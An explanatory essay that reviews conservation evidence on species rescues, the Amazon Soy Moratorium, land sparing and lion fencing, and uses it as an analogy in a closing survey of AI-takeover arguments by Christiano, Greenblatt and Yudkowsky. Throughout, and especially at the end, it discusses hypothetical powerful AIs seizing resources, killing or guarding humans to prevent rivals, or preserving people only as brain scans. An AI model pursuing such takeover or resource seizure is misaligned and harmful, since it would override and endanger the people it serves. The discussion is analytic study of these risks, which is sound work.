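A list of rescued species can make conservation look better than it is, because it leaves out the failures. In *Inevitable fates?*, Smith, Ewen and colleagues (2026) dealt with this by finding every bird and mammal species known to have fallen below 50 wild individuals since 1950. They had enough information to judge the outcome for 141 species, including those that nobody had tried to save.

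Conservationists had taken direct action for 51 of these species, for example by killing predators, providing nest boxes or breeding animals in captivity. Of those, 31 recovered to at least 100 individuals and six went extinct. Among the 90 species that received no direct action, two recovered and 33 went extinct. Laws, park designations and public campaigns were not clearly linked to recovery unless conservationists also took direct action.

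The Lord Howe woodhen, a flightless bird from a small Australian island, was one of the recoveries. An estimated 23 were left by the late 1970s. Conservationists removed the island's feral pigs and cats, bred woodhens in captivity for four years and released them. The population then stayed at around 200 for decades. In 2019 a team poisoned the island's rodents, after taking woodhens into care to keep them away from the bait. By 2024 there were 1,638 woodhens.

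Conservationists did not choose species at random and may have picked the ones that were easiest to save. Smith and colleagues found no sign that conservationists had avoided particular kinds of threat, but still thought this bias was plausible. They more confidently rejected the idea that people mostly joined in after a species had begun to recover, because action usually started while numbers were falling. Poor records might also have exaggerated the number of tiny populations that nobody helped, but the link between direct action and recovery remained when Smith and colleagues randomly removed half of the surviving species in that group.

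Some species died out because people delayed acting. Conservationists knew for more than a decade that the Christmas Island pipistrelle, a small bat, was in trouble, but Smith and colleagues attribute the lack of intervention to indecision rather than a decision to let the bat die out. This is a case of an agent caring slightly but never getting around to acting, a failure that Greenblatt considered unlikely in a powerful AI.

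The broadest evaluation is a meta-analysis, *The positive impact of conservation action* (Langhammer, Bull and colleagues, 2024). It combines the results of 186 studies that tracked some measure of nature over time and compared it with an estimate of what would have happened without conservation action. The studies contained 665 trials, each with its own measure, such as the abundance of one species.

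| Result of the trial | Share of trials |
|---|---|
| Nature improved, and did better than with no action | 45.4% |
| Nature declined, but more slowly than with no action | 20.6% |
| Nature declined, and did worse than with no action | 20.6% |
| Nature improved, but by less than with no action | 11.6% |
| No difference | 1.8% |

Conservation helped in two-thirds of the trials, but in nearly a third it did worse than doing nothing. In one American case, herbicide meant for invasive plants harmed native ones. In India, pulling out an invasive alga made it spread. An agent that wants to help can still do harm if it doesn't understand what it is helping.

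Controlling invasive or otherwise troublesome species had the largest average effect, about 7 on a standard statistical scale. Measures to reduce habitat loss averaged 5.6 and protected areas 1.4. Half of the studies came from Western Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand, so the results are weaker evidence about the tropical countries where most clearing for beef, soy and palm oil happens.

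Conservation has not stopped the overall decline. In *Past conservation efforts reveal which actions lead to positive outcomes for species*, Simkins, Sutherland and colleagues (2025) found that 1,220 amphibians, birds and mammals had moved to a worse Red List category since 1980, while 201 had moved to a better one. Twenty-five species went from the safest category to critically endangered, and none went the other way. Nearly every species that improved had some conservation measure in place, but so did more than half of all the species in the study, and often the measure was only a possible overlap with a protected area. There is stronger evidence that conservation helped in the judgments of experts, who credited it for 71% of the improvements among birds and mammals and named another cause for only 5.5%.

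*Measuring trends in extinction risk* describes an estimate of how much conservation slowed the decline of birds. The Red List Index, which falls as a group's average extinction risk rises, fell by 0.49% for birds between 1988 and 2008. Without the improvements that conservation achieved, it would have fallen by 0.58%. Conservation therefore reduced the decline by about a sixth, though this estimate misses species that would have become more endangered without help.

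Conservation has therefore been much better at preventing extinction than at keeping species common. Rescuing a few dozen birds can be cheap, while restoring a species across half a continent means taking land back from farmers. Many people also seem to care more about whether a species exists than about how many members it has. An AI that cared about people in the same way might keep a few thousand of them alive while taking what everyone else needed.

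### The Amazon Soy Moratorium

Unlike most island rescues, the Amazon Soy Moratorium directly restrained a large industry. In 2006 Greenpeace campaigned against soy from cleared rainforest, and soy traders faced boycotts and damage to their reputations. The traders who bought about 90% of the Amazon's soy agreed to stop buying or financing crops from Amazon land cleared after July 2006, a cutoff the parties later moved to July 2008. The pact was temporary until 2016, when they extended it indefinitely.

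Rausch, Reis and colleagues (2026) explain how the moratorium worked in *The rise and fall of the Amazon Soy Moratorium*. The share of new soy fields that farmers made by clearing forest directly fell from nearly a third before the agreement to almost zero afterward. Farmers could expand onto between 9.7 and 15 million hectares cleared before the cutoff, much of it pasture, and the Amazon's soy area more than tripled. The traders shared one system for monitoring individual farms, so no company had to build its own.

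The moratorium caused only part of the fall in deforestation. DW's *Brazil's soy giants clear way for deforestation* (2026) cites the Brazilian research institute IPAM as saying that deforestation fell by around 70% in the monitored areas. But Brazil was also enforcing its forest laws more strictly in those years. Rausch and colleagues estimate that the moratorium itself reduced deforestation by 35% in places at risk from soy, or 1.8 million hectares over its first ten years.

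That estimate comes from a 2020 study by Robert Heilmayr, Rausch and two colleagues. They used difference-in-differences with a third comparison added, and gave a margin of error of 0.9 million hectares either way. Some of the forest the moratorium saved was outside soy farms. People often clear land in the hope of selling it to a soy farmer later, and the moratorium made such land less valuable.

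Part of the clearing probably moved elsewhere. The Cerrado, a savanna next to the Amazon, also has good soy land, and the moratorium didn't cover it. Nelson Villoria and colleagues estimated in 2022 that displaced clearing within Brazil offsets 43–50% of the deforestation that such soy agreements prevent. If that share applied to the full 1.8 million hectares, the net reduction would be about 0.9–1.0 million. Rausch and colleagues acknowledge that some pressure may have shifted to the Cerrado, but call the moratorium the most effective voluntary agreement of its kind.

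### Why the traders left

The moratorium had always annoyed many Brazilian farmers and politicians. Brazil's Forest Code lets landowners in the Amazon clear part of their forest, usually up to a fifth. But nearly every large trader refused soy grown on land cleared after 2008, even if the farmer had cleared it legally. Producers' groups said the moratorium imposed costs on farmers and held back development. Some opponents also objected to foreign interference in how Brazilians used their land. Brazil's antitrust agency investigated whether the traders were operating as a cartel.

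The decisive change came when Mato Grosso and other leading soy states passed laws that withdrew tax incentives from companies whose environmental rules were stricter than national law. Most of the traders left the pact in early 2026. Their industry association, ABIOVE, told DW that it would continue to follow the Forest Code. In July the Supreme Court was still considering whether the state laws were constitutional, but the researchers warned that its decision might come too late to save the pact.

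Rausch and colleagues dispute that the moratorium was expensive for soy farmers. Soy farms had only about 60,000 hectares of forest that their owners could still legally clear, equivalent to less than 1% of the region's soy area. The same farms had 1.7 million hectares of eligible land already clear, enough to expand production by nearly 20%. Farm-gate prices were, on average, no lower in markets under the moratorium than in nearby markets outside it, which also counts against the cartel charge.

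A small average cost can still be large for a few people. Owners had legally cleared about 739,000 hectares of land suitable for soy since 2008, mostly on properties that didn't grow it, and the moratorium kept those owners out of the best market. Rausch and colleagues suspect that people who profit from expanding the frontier, more than struggling soy farmers, drove at least part of the opposition.

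The researchers are not neutral. One works for WWF-Brazil and another for Greenpeace Brazil. Both organisations took part in the working group that ran the moratorium and are supporting it in the court case. WWF-Switzerland also helped fund the research. The data and code are public, so other researchers can check the land figures and the price comparison, but the claim about opponents' motives is harder to check.

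One projection is that the end of the moratorium will cause an extra 1.4 million hectares of deforestation over the next decade, with a margin of error of 0.67 million. That is about 17% of the area cleared in the Brazilian Amazon over the past decade. The projection assumes that the moratorium would have kept working about as well as before, and it leaves out the growth of biofuels. Eduardo Vanin, a soy market analyst, told DW he expected soy in Mato Grosso's part of the Amazon to expand by 150,000 hectares, and he did not predict a dramatic rise in deforestation.

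Buyers may replace some of the lost pressure. Fourteen large European companies, including the supermarkets Lidl and Aldi, said they would stop buying soy products unless they could fully trace the supply chain. The United States government also cited Mato Grosso's law in June 2026 in justifying a 25% tariff on Brazil. But the European Union postponed its own law against imports linked to deforestation, and China, which gets about 70% of its imported soy from Brazil, is a much larger customer.

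### Enforcement in Brazil

Forest loss in Brazil was falling while the moratorium collapsed. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's government had revived a federal plan against deforestation and increased the penalties for environmental crimes. After the 41% fall in 2025, Brazil's loss of primary forest from causes other than fire was the lowest on record, according to the World Resources Institute.

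The 41% is a before-and-after figure, with all the weaknesses of the park example. It leaves out fires, but that removes only some of the effect of the lull that followed the extreme fires of 2024. A good comparison is hard to find because federal enforcement covers the whole Brazilian Amazon. As a rough check, loss from causes other than fire reached a record high in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in the same year, so Brazil wasn't just following a worldwide trend. But the two countries differ in so many ways that this comparison can't show how much of the fall was due to enforcement.

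A longer record from Brazil suggests that enforcement reduces clearing and that its gains are easily lost. Official monitoring recorded about 4,600 square kilometres of clearing in the Brazilian Amazon in 2012. Clearing rose to about 13,000 square kilometres in 2021, after the government weakened enforcement, and fell to about 5,800 in 2025, after the government strengthened it again. Farm lobbies have since promoted a bill to restrict the use of satellite images in enforcement, and Congress has overturned the president's vetoes of a law that weakens environmental licensing.

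### What made protection last

The Uganda payments, the island rescues and the soy moratorium all required people to give up fairly little. Soy farmers could accept a ban on new clearing because they had plenty of old pasture to plant. This resembles the example of 100 parcels, where the species survives if a few people leave their poorest land alone. Beef would be a harder case if ranchers had no cleared land left to move onto.

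The moratorium also put nearly all the traders under the same rule. If only half of them had refused soy from newly cleared land, farmers could have sold them the crop from old fields and sold the crop from new fields to the rest, without clearing any less forest. Rausch and colleagues expect this to happen if each company now makes its own promise. They would like any successor to the moratorium to judge whole properties, so that farmers can't split their harvest between strict and lax buyers.

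Such rules depend on somebody checking the land. A Brazilian decree already allows the environment ministry to publish a list of properties with no deforestation since 2008, which every buyer could use. Under a rival scheme run by federal prosecutors, each company monitors its own suppliers and hires auditors to check a sample of its purchases. Rausch and colleagues think this scheme would leave more loopholes than the public list. Carbon credits had a worse version of this weakness, because sellers could earn money from a forecast that nobody could check until years later.

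It also mattered that the cutoff date stayed at July 2008 once the parties had agreed on it. Someone who breaks the Forest Code can often settle the matter later and use the land legally, which gives speculators a reason to clear now and wait. While it lasted, the moratorium kept land cleared after July 2008 out of the main soy market. Some people have proposed restoring it with a cutoff of 2020, to match the European law. That would reward everyone who cleared land between the two dates, and others might clear more in the hope of another amnesty.

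But a fixed rule was no help once the traders had a reason to abandon it. They had joined because boycotts threatened their business, and most left when staying would have lost them tax breaks. The animals needed the forest as much in 2026 as in 2006, but they had no way to make the traders stay. An AI that spared people only because its customers or rivals would otherwise punish it would have a similar reason to stop if that pressure weakened, even if sparing them still took few resources.

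## Field studies of separating wildlife from people and of living alongside it

The soy moratorium kept new fields out of the forest, which is a form of separation. Some conservationists would rather let farms and wildlife share land, with more trees among the crops and fewer chemicals on them. People who protect lions are similarly divided between fencing lions in and helping villagers live near them. Researchers on each side have counted birds, trees and lions in many places, and the better approach depends a good deal on the species.

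### The density–yield curve

Land sparing means growing food on as little land as possible and leaving or restoring wild habitat on the rest. Land sharing means making room for wild species on the farms themselves, for example by keeping ponds and old trees. Land sharing usually produces less food per hectare, so farmers need more land to grow the same amount. That can mean clearing forest elsewhere, which a visitor to a farm full of birds doesn't see.

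In *Farming and the fate of wild nature*, Green, Cornell and colleagues (2005) proposed comparing the two strategies with a curve for each species. The horizontal axis shows yield, the amount of food a hectare produces, and the vertical axis shows how many animals live on that hectare. Wild habitat, with zero yield, is at the left end, and the most intensive farms are at the right.

Suppose a district of 1,000 hectares must grow 2,000 tonnes of food a year. Intensive farms yield four tonnes a hectare and gentle farms two. Under sharing, gentle farms cover the whole district. Under sparing, intensive farms cover 500 hectares and the other 500 stay wild. Three invented birds fare very differently:

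| Bird | Birds per 100 hectares: wild / gentle / intensive | Total under sharing | Total under sparing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest kingfisher | 10 / 2 / 0 | 20 | 50 |
| Woodland thrush | 10 / 8 / 0 | 80 | 50 |
| Field lark | 1 / 6 / 2 | 60 | 15 |

Gentle farming already reduces the kingfisher's density by four-fifths. Doubling the yield can't do much more harm, so the kingfisher does best when farmers concentrate the damage in one place. The thrush tolerates gentle farming and suffers most of its losses when farms become intensive, so it does better under sharing. The lark would number only 10 if nobody farmed the district.

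Because gentle farms here produce half the maximum yield, sharing is better for a bird if its density on gentle farms is higher than the average of its densities in wild habitat and on intensive farms. Sparing is better if it is lower. That average is 5 for both the kingfisher and the thrush. On a graph, the kingfisher's curve is convex and lies below a straight line between its two ends, while the thrush's is concave and lies above the line.

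Growing less food helps both forest birds but doesn't change which strategy suits each. If the district needs only 1,000 tonnes, it has 75 kingfishers and 75 thrushes under sparing, and 60 kingfishers and 90 thrushes under sharing.

Meunier (2019) put such curves into an economic model of a crop grown in the habitat of a valuable species. As the species' value rises, the best yield rises if the curve is convex and falls if it is concave. Someone who comes to care more about a species therefore can't tell whether to raise or lower yields until somebody has counted the animals.

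### Birds and trees in Ghana and India

Ben Phalan, Malvika Onial, Andrew Balmford and Rhys Green published the first large test in *Science* in 2011. Phalan worked in the forests and farmland of southwestern Ghana, and Onial on the upper Ganges plain in northern India. They measured farm yields and counted birds and trees in wild habitat and on various kinds of farmland, covering more than 600 species. They fitted a curve to the data for each species and calculated how large its regional population would be under different ways of growing the same amount of food.

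They called a species a winner if farming made its total population larger than it would be with no farming, and a loser if farming made it smaller. In both countries, there were more losers than winners. Most losers, both birds and trees, would have larger populations under sparing than under sharing. This was particularly true of species with small global ranges, which are often most at risk of extinction. The result held at current levels of food production and at the higher levels expected in the future.

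Simply counting species would have made land sharing look better. A single kingfisher passing through a cocoa farm adds as much to the count as a healthy breeding population. Phalan told the University of Cambridge (2013) that farmland with some natural vegetation had more species of birds and trees than fields of oil palm, rice or wheat, but produced far less food and profit per hectare. It was also poor habitat for most species compared with forest.

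Phalan (2018), in *What Have We Learned from the Land Sparing-sharing Model?*, reviewed the tests that followed, including studies of birds in Uganda, on the Kazakh steppe and on the grasslands of Brazil and Uruguay; birds and dung beetles in Colombia; and birds, trees and dung beetles in Mexico. In each place, most species would have larger populations under land sparing. Balmford, Bateman and colleagues (2025), in *Sustainable high-yield farming is essential for bending the curve of biodiversity loss*, reached the same conclusion from studies of almost 2,000 species on five continents.

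The consistency across forests and grasslands is impressive, but all the studies Phalan listed, except the Colombian one, involved members of one small team that Green credited in a 2016 talk, *Would land sharing or land sparing allow more wild species to survive?* The population figures are also projections, because the researchers compared places farmed in different ways rather than watching a region switch from one strategy to the other.

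Ceaușu, Leclère and Newbold (2025), in *Geography and availability of natural habitat determine whether cropland intensification or expansion*, found more mixed results worldwide. They modelled a 1% rise in food production in every place that grew maize, soy, wheat or rice, achieved either by raising yields or by clearing natural vegetation. Raising yields kept more species than clearing did in 83% of soy landscapes, 64% of wheat landscapes and 57% of rice landscapes, but in only 29% of maize landscapes. Higher yields could also affect wildlife in the natural vegetation beside the fields, an effect that a simple map of spared land would not show.

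Ceaușu and colleagues estimated the number of species, the total number of animals and the mix of common and rare species at local sites, whereas Phalan's method estimates each species' population across a region, which is more closely tied to whether the species goes extinct. As Phalan points out, a species can decline by 99% at a site and still count as present. Ceaușu and colleagues nevertheless agree with supporters of land sparing that farmers should avoid expanding into largely natural landscapes.

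### Objections to land sparing

Farmers who double their yields may not halve the land they farm. Suppose the gentle farms in the example double their yields. They could now grow the district's 2,000 tonnes on 500 hectares, but food becomes cheaper, and people buy 2,800 tonnes. The farmers then need 700 hectares, so the district spares 300 instead of 500. Economists call this a rebound effect. If demand more than doubled, for example because farmers began exporting, higher yields would lead them to farm more than the original 1,000 hectares.

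The plant breeder Norman Borlaug thought that the Green Revolution, the spread of high-yielding crops from the 1960s, had spared about 560 million hectares. Phalan cites a later estimate of around 20 million, of which only 2 million were forest. Most of the extra yield made food more plentiful and cheaper. Phalan concludes that higher yields overall slow clearing slightly, but not reliably.

The effect of higher yields on forests also depends on where they rise. Better pasture in Latin America has tended to go with more deforestation, since it makes ranching at the forest's edge more profitable, though policies to protect the forest can prevent this. Higher yields of a staple crop such as maize, grown far from the forest and sold locally, are less likely to lead to clearing because local demand is limited, while ranchers at the forest's edge may be able to sell almost any amount of beef abroad.

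Supporters of sparing reply that raising yields was always meant to go with protecting the land, for example through zoning or loans that farmers lose if they clear more forest. Protection may itself raise yields. The economist Ester Boserup observed that farmers prefer to spread onto new land while there is plenty of it, because getting more from each field takes more labour. After the moratorium closed the forest to Brazil's soy farmers, they planted old pasture.

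Sparing helps wildlife only if the protection works. The ecologist William Laurance generally favoured sparing, but warned in Mongabay's *Controversial study finds intensive farming partnered with strict protected areas is best* (2011) that people were encroaching on many tropical reserves. In the kingfisher example, if people destroyed 250 of the 500 spared hectares, 25 kingfishers would remain, compared with 20 under sharing. If they destroyed 350, only 15 would remain, and sharing would have been better. In 2016 Green still said that the benefits of sparing were "only theoretical" until somebody tested policies that could deliver them.

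The field lark illustrates a different objection. People have farmed much of Europe for thousands of years, and many of its birds, flowers and butterflies now live in hay meadows and lightly grazed pasture. In *Beyond Biodiversity Conservation*, Loos and von Wehrden (2018) defend land sharing in these places, where farming has shaped both the wildlife and local culture. Wild grazing animals once kept some of this land open, but several of those species are extinct, so an abandoned meadow often turns into woodland rather than the habitat that existed before farming.

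Phalan replies that the farms with the most wildlife produce too little food to serve as a model for farming in general. Europe could still keep some of them for their species, provided it grows the missing food elsewhere. Claire Feniuk and colleagues tested this idea in eastern Poland in 2019, using 175 species of birds and sedges. Simple sparing did much better than sharing, but more species did best when very gentle farming continued on about a third of the spared land and the rest returned to nature.

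Choosing the right land can matter as much as the amount. *Using the natural capital framework to integrate biodiversity*, a 2025 economic comparison, estimates that raising yields by just under 4% could do as much for biodiversity as adding 600,000 hectares of wildlife-friendly land under land sharing. The estimate assumes planners choose the land where wildlife would gain most. Dividing the land equally between areas, a common way to run such schemes, roughly halves the gain.

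Other critics object to the emphasis on tonnes of food. Joern Fischer and colleagues argue in *Land Sparing Versus Land Sharing* (2014) that food production is not the same as food security, which depends on whether people can get the food they need. Phalan accepts the distinction and gives the example of American maize, which has high yields but goes largely to livestock and fuel. Changing who gets the food could help the hungry without clearing more land, but it wouldn't make low-intensity farms any better for the kingfisher.

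### Fencing African lions

Unlike kingfishers, lions kill cattle and people. Packer and colleagues had earlier counted more than 560 people killed by lions in Tanzania between 1990 and 2005. People have done far more harm to lions. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Fences may be best route to saving African lions* reported in 2013 that lions had lost 75% of their range in a century and that their numbers had fallen from 200,000 to about 30,000.

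The ecologist Craig Packer (2013) and dozens of colleagues studied 42 sites, some of them fenced, in 11 African countries. They compared the number of lions living at each site with an estimate of how many it could support. They usually based this estimate on the amount of prey, but used rainfall and soil where nobody had counted the prey.

Most fenced lion populations were near or above their potential density, while many unfenced ones were far below it. Unfenced reserves did worse where they had little money or many people living nearby. A fenced reserve could often succeed on $500 per square kilometre a year, but an unfenced one needed $2,000 to keep its lions at even half their potential density.

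Building a fence costs about $3,000 a kilometre. A square reserve of 400 square kilometres needs 80 kilometres of fence, or $600 per square kilometre protected. A square reserve of 10,000 square kilometres needs 400 kilometres of fence, or only $120 per square kilometre. Very large reserves therefore cost the least to fence for their area, but they are also the most likely to contain migrating herds that need to cross the boundary.

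Packer and colleagues report that lions in Zimbabwe's fenced Savé Valley Conservancy recovered from about six in 1998 to nearly 170 in 2011. To forecast the future of each lion population they studied, they extended its growth rate over the previous ten years for another century. They expected all the fenced populations to stay near their potential, but fewer than half of the unfenced ones to remain above even 10% of theirs for the next 20 to 40 years. The forecast is crude, because a population that declined over one decade may not keep declining for a century.

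Creel, Becker and colleagues (2013), in *Conserving large populations of lions*, replied that Packer's team was wrong to measure success by a population's size relative to its potential. In ten of the 17 fenced reserves, a population at 10% of its potential would contain five lions or fewer. By that standard, 29 lions spread over ten reserves could count as ten successes, while 640 lions in Tanzania's enormous Selous reserve could count as a failure. They also noted that Packer's graph showed more than half of the unfenced populations staying above 10% for 75 years, which contradicted the text of his team's paper.

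The fenced and unfenced reserves also differed in other ways:

| | Fenced | Unfenced |
|---|---|---|
| Median size | 399 km² | 4,471 km² |
| Median annual spending per km² | $1,900 | $251 |
| Populations to which managers added lions | 56% | 0% |

Any of these differences could explain some of the fences' apparent success. In South Africa, managers can reintroduce lions only after building a lion-proof fence, so many fenced populations began as deliberate and well-funded projects. When Creel and colleagues repeated the analysis, excluding populations that were above their potential and adjusting for spending, they found no detectable benefit from fences.

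That test may have been too harsh, because it excluded many of the populations in which fencing had worked best. Packer, Swanson and colleagues (2013) objected to this exclusion in *The case for fencing remains intact*. They also defended density as a measure, because lions affect the rest of the ecosystem. A few hundred lions scattered over a vast reserve may be too few to keep its grazing animals in check.

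Creel and colleagues calculated that unfenced reserves keep many more lions per dollar than fenced ones. In Packer's data, however, spending per lion varied widely within each type. Among unfenced reserves, the Serengeti spent about $5,000 a year per lion and the Maasai Mara in Kenya spent about $54,000. Among fenced reserves, Savé Valley spent about $6,000 and Phinda, a small reserve in South Africa, spent about $53,000. These budgets also pay for roads and protect many other animals, so the figures don't really measure the cost of conserving lions alone.

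The case for a fence is strongest around a small reserve with villages on every side. South Africa's Kruger National Park and the Kgalagadi park on its border with Botswana provide some evidence for fencing larger reserves, since both are huge, fenced and hold nearly as many animals as they can support. But neither shows what would happen to the Serengeti if a fence blocked its wildebeest migration. In Botswana, fences that the government built to protect cattle from disease kept wildebeest from reaching water during the droughts of the 1980s, and tens of thousands died.

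### Bears, wolves and lynx in Europe

Europe has too little empty land to protect its wolves by keeping them apart from people. A pack there often uses 100 to 300 square kilometres. At 200 each, 50 packs with separate territories would need 10,000 square kilometres, more than the area of almost any European national park. Wolves have come back anyway, mostly outside parks.

Guillaume Chapron and colleagues documented the recovery of Europe's large predators in *Science* in 2014. They gathered population estimates for the continent, excluding Russia, Belarus and Ukraine, and found at least one species of large predator living permanently on about a third of the land. Most populations were stable or growing. The recovery extended beyond wilderness, with wolves living in areas that averaged about 37 people per square kilometre. Petra Kaczensky and colleagues surveyed the years up to 2023 and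 found that numbers had risen further.

| Species | Chapron and colleagues, 2014 | Kaczensky and colleagues, 2024 | Status in European Union law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf | more than 12,000 | about 23,000 | Protected, but countries may allow hunting |
| Brown bear | about 17,000 | about 20,500 | Strictly protected |
| Eurasian lynx | about 9,000 | about 9,400 | Strictly protected, except in Estonia |

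Chapron and colleagues credited the recovery of large predators to protective laws, public support and practical measures such as guard dogs and electric fences around sheep. It also helped that many people left the countryside during the twentieth century, forests grew back on abandoned farms, and deer became plentiful. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the laws, so it is hard to say how much of the recovery they caused. But the recovery does show that large predators can survive without land that is nearly empty of people.

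Living alongside wolves still costs farmers money and work. Wolves kill about 56,000 farm animals a year in the European Union, or about 0.02% of the livestock in the areas considered, according to a 2025 study by Cecilia Di Bernardi and colleagues. Governments pay roughly €17 million a year in compensation. The average loss is tiny, but a single shepherd can lose 20 sheep in a night. The compensation also leaves out much of the work of training dogs, moving fences and watching the flock at night.

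Opposition grew along with the number of wolves. In December 2024 the members of the Bern Convention, a European wildlife treaty, voted to lower the wolf's status from "strictly protected" to "protected". The European Union changed its law to match in June 2025. Countries can now allow more hunting if they keep their wolf populations healthy, or they can keep stricter rules. The change does not mean that coexistence has failed, and it may make wolves easier for rural people to accept, but it removes a safeguard that helped the wolves return.

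Bears remain strictly protected, though governments can permit killing them to keep people safe. One human death can change policy on living alongside bears much faster than a bear population can recover. Romania more than doubled its annual limit on bear killings to 481 in 2024 after a bear killed a young hiker. In 2025 Slovakia's government approved shooting about 350 bears, roughly a quarter of the country's estimated population, after another fatal attack.

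### What each strategy needs, and how it fails

Separating wildlife from people takes a lot of space. A single pride of lions can use more than 1,000 square kilometres in a year, and a reserve must hold many prides if the population is to last, because small populations gradually lose genetic variety. As a rule of thumb, a population with N breeding animals loses about 1/(2N) of its variety in each generation. A population with ten breeding lions therefore loses about 5% per generation and keeps about 60% of its original variety after ten generations, while one with 100 keeps about 95%.

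Packer and colleagues reported that inbreeding had already reduced reproduction and resistance to disease in several small lion populations. Managers can prevent much of this by moving lions between reserves, but the lions then depend on managers continuing to move them. Populations that live alongside people can be isolated too. The lynx in Slovenia and Croatia descend from six animals released in 1973, and conservationists have had to bring in others from Slovakia and Romania because of inbreeding.

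One of the better arguments for land sharing is that wildlife-friendly farming between two forests might help animals move from one to the other. Phalan gives the example of two sloth species in Costa Rica. The two-toed sloth travels through shaded cocoa farms, but the three-toed sloth needs continuous forest or strips of trees along rivers. Wildlife-friendly farming therefore helps the three-toed sloth less, even though it finds farmland harder to cross.

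A reserve also needs a border that people respect. Andrew Loveridge and colleagues reported in 2007 that sport hunters around Zimbabwe's Hwange National Park had killed 72% of the adult male lions the team had tagged inside it. When a male near the boundary dies, another may move into the empty territory and die there too, so hunting outside a park can reduce the number of lions deep inside it. If lions are in danger within five kilometres of the boundary, only a quarter of a square reserve 20 kilometres on each side is safe, compared with 81% of one 100 kilometres on each side. A fence keeps lions away from the danger, but it needs constant repair, and poachers can turn its wire into snares.

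Coexistence needs less land than separation, but farmers have to put up with some losses every year, and taxpayers have to keep paying for them. Sweden handles this unusually well for reindeer herders. It pays them according to how many lynx and wolverines breed on their grazing land, rather than how many reindeer the predators kill. Herders who protect their reindeer keep the whole payment, and they have a reason to want the predators there. The payments last only as long as the government funds them, and coexistence between people and a powerful AI would similarly depend on the AI staying willing to accept some losses.

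Separating wildlife from people can harm people who did very little to endanger the wildlife. When Uganda created national parks for mountain gorillas in 1991, it evicted the Batwa, who had lived in those forests by hunting and gathering. Many became landless labourers. Thirty years later, Uganda's Constitutional Court ruled that they had not received adequate compensation. The number of gorillas has increased since the parks were created, but farming had destroyed far more of their forest than the Batwa had.

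Phalan stresses that land sparing separates nature from farming, not from people, and that protecting much more of the Earth should not mean expelling those who live there. Fencing villages can keep wildlife away from people who stay in a reserve. Packer and colleagues suggested that this might be necessary to keep lions out of the 40 villages inside Mozambique's Niassa reserve, where about 30,000 people live.

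## Arguments about whether an AI would care slightly and what sparing people would cost

Nobody has seen a powerful AI decide what to do with humanity, so the evidence on whether it would spare people consists of arguments and expert judgement. Much of this is in essays and comment threads where a few AI researchers answer one another. Their numbers are guesses, even when they look precise. Most of these researchers agree that sparing people would take very little of an AI's resources, but they disagree about whether it would care enough to do it.

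### What sparing people would cost

In the comments under *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano guessed that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by between a trillionth and a billionth. Sparing people would mainly delay the AI, because it would have to slow its industrial growth or first protect people from the damage. Christiano expected the delay to be closer to a month than a year, and thought Soares's view of how fast AI will advance implied only hours or days.

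In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt also estimated that sparing people would delay the AI's expansion by probably less than a month and very likely less than a year. The AI could expand at full speed until it was able to build shelters, pause while it moved people into them, and then continue. Keeping the Earth in good condition by building more in space would delay the expansion by less than three years and probably less than one.

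Even a patient AI loses something by waiting, because the universe is expanding and distant galaxies are passing out of reach. Suppose the matter an AI could ever reach shrinks by one part in five billion a year. Starting a month late would then lose about one part in 60 billion, and starting three years late about one part in 1.7 billion. Leaving people the space they need afterwards would take a much smaller share. Greenblatt estimated that giving them a star would take far less than one part in a hundred billion billion of the AI's eventual resources.

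Greenblatt thought the AI could use even fewer resources, perhaps only a trillionth of what it has, by scanning people's brains and running them as software. Greenblatt counts this as death if the person would still object after thinking it over. An AI that cared very slightly about people might therefore preserve them in a form that many of them would refuse.

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Yudkowsky calculated how much energy an AI would lose if it surrounded the Sun with solar collectors but left a gap for the Earth. The Earth covers about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the sky as seen from the Sun, so the AI would lose that share of its energy. Keeping only people's bodies running would take much less energy. A human body uses about 100 watts, so eight billion people use 800 gigawatts, or roughly one part in 200,000 of the sunlight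 that reaches the Earth.

Soares's second reason for expecting an AI to kill people was that it might have to stop them from building a rival. The researcher Carl Shulman answered that guarding people would also take few resources, since several superintelligent AI guards for each person would use little energy compared with the person's own body. Christiano thought a moderately advanced civilization could use less than a trillionth of its resources to reduce the chance of serious trouble from humanity to less than one in a billion.

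All of these shares are tiny compared with the 0.07% of world output that governments spend on biodiversity and landscapes. If an AI cared about people as much as governments care about nature, and valued additional resources in roughly the way governments do, it would be willing to give up far more than it would need to keep everyone alive.

### Why a low price is not enough

Yudkowsky's essay argues against the idea that an AI would leave the Earth alone just because the solar system is large. The Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's fortune, then about $170 billion, was $77. Arnault won't send a stranger $77 just because it is a tiny part of his fortune, though he might spend it on something he wanted.

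Random spending wouldn't help. Arnault could make about 2.2 billion purchases of $77 before running out of money, but there are far more than 2.2 billion things to buy, so he probably wouldn't buy any particular one.

The comparison shows that an argument from the size of the solar system needs another premise, that the AI wants people to survive. Yudkowsky stresses that it does not imply that Arnault never does any good. In conservation, too, having the means to save a species has not always been enough. Australia could surely have afforded to act sooner for the Christmas Island pipistrelle, but the bat died out while people were deciding what to do.

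Yudkowsky argues that comparative advantage does not guarantee that people could buy their sunlight from an AI. This economic principle says that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything, but he says it assumes that both countries go on existing and keep their land. Suppose a person living on a plot of land produces goods worth $10 a year to an AI, while machines on the same plot would produce $1,000 worth. The AI gains more by trading with the person than by ignoring them, but it gains much more by taking the plot.

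Another hope is that an AI might be easygoing and stop once it had enough. Yudkowsky answers that companies make money from AIs that persist with hard problems, so a company that built a lazy one would replace it. A lazy AI might also build a more energetic one to do its work. Greenblatt agrees that one AI's lack of ambition would offer little safety if others wanted to expand and nobody stopped them. Neither argument applies if governments or the AIs themselves can enforce a limit.

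### Whether an AI would care at all

Christiano thinks that if killing people would gain an AI only a billionth more resources, even a very weak preference for or against their survival should outweigh that gain and decide what the AI does. The argument also implies that an AI that slightly disliked people would have little reason to spare them.

A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. Christiano pointed out that people would spend far more than that on many odd causes, such as helping aliens, treating fictional characters well and respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He expected an AI's preferences to be similarly messy, because training doesn't produce one clean goal. There are many ways an AI might come to care a little about the civilization that created it. Christiano could imagine putting the chance that it would care as low as 50%, but not as low as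 10%.

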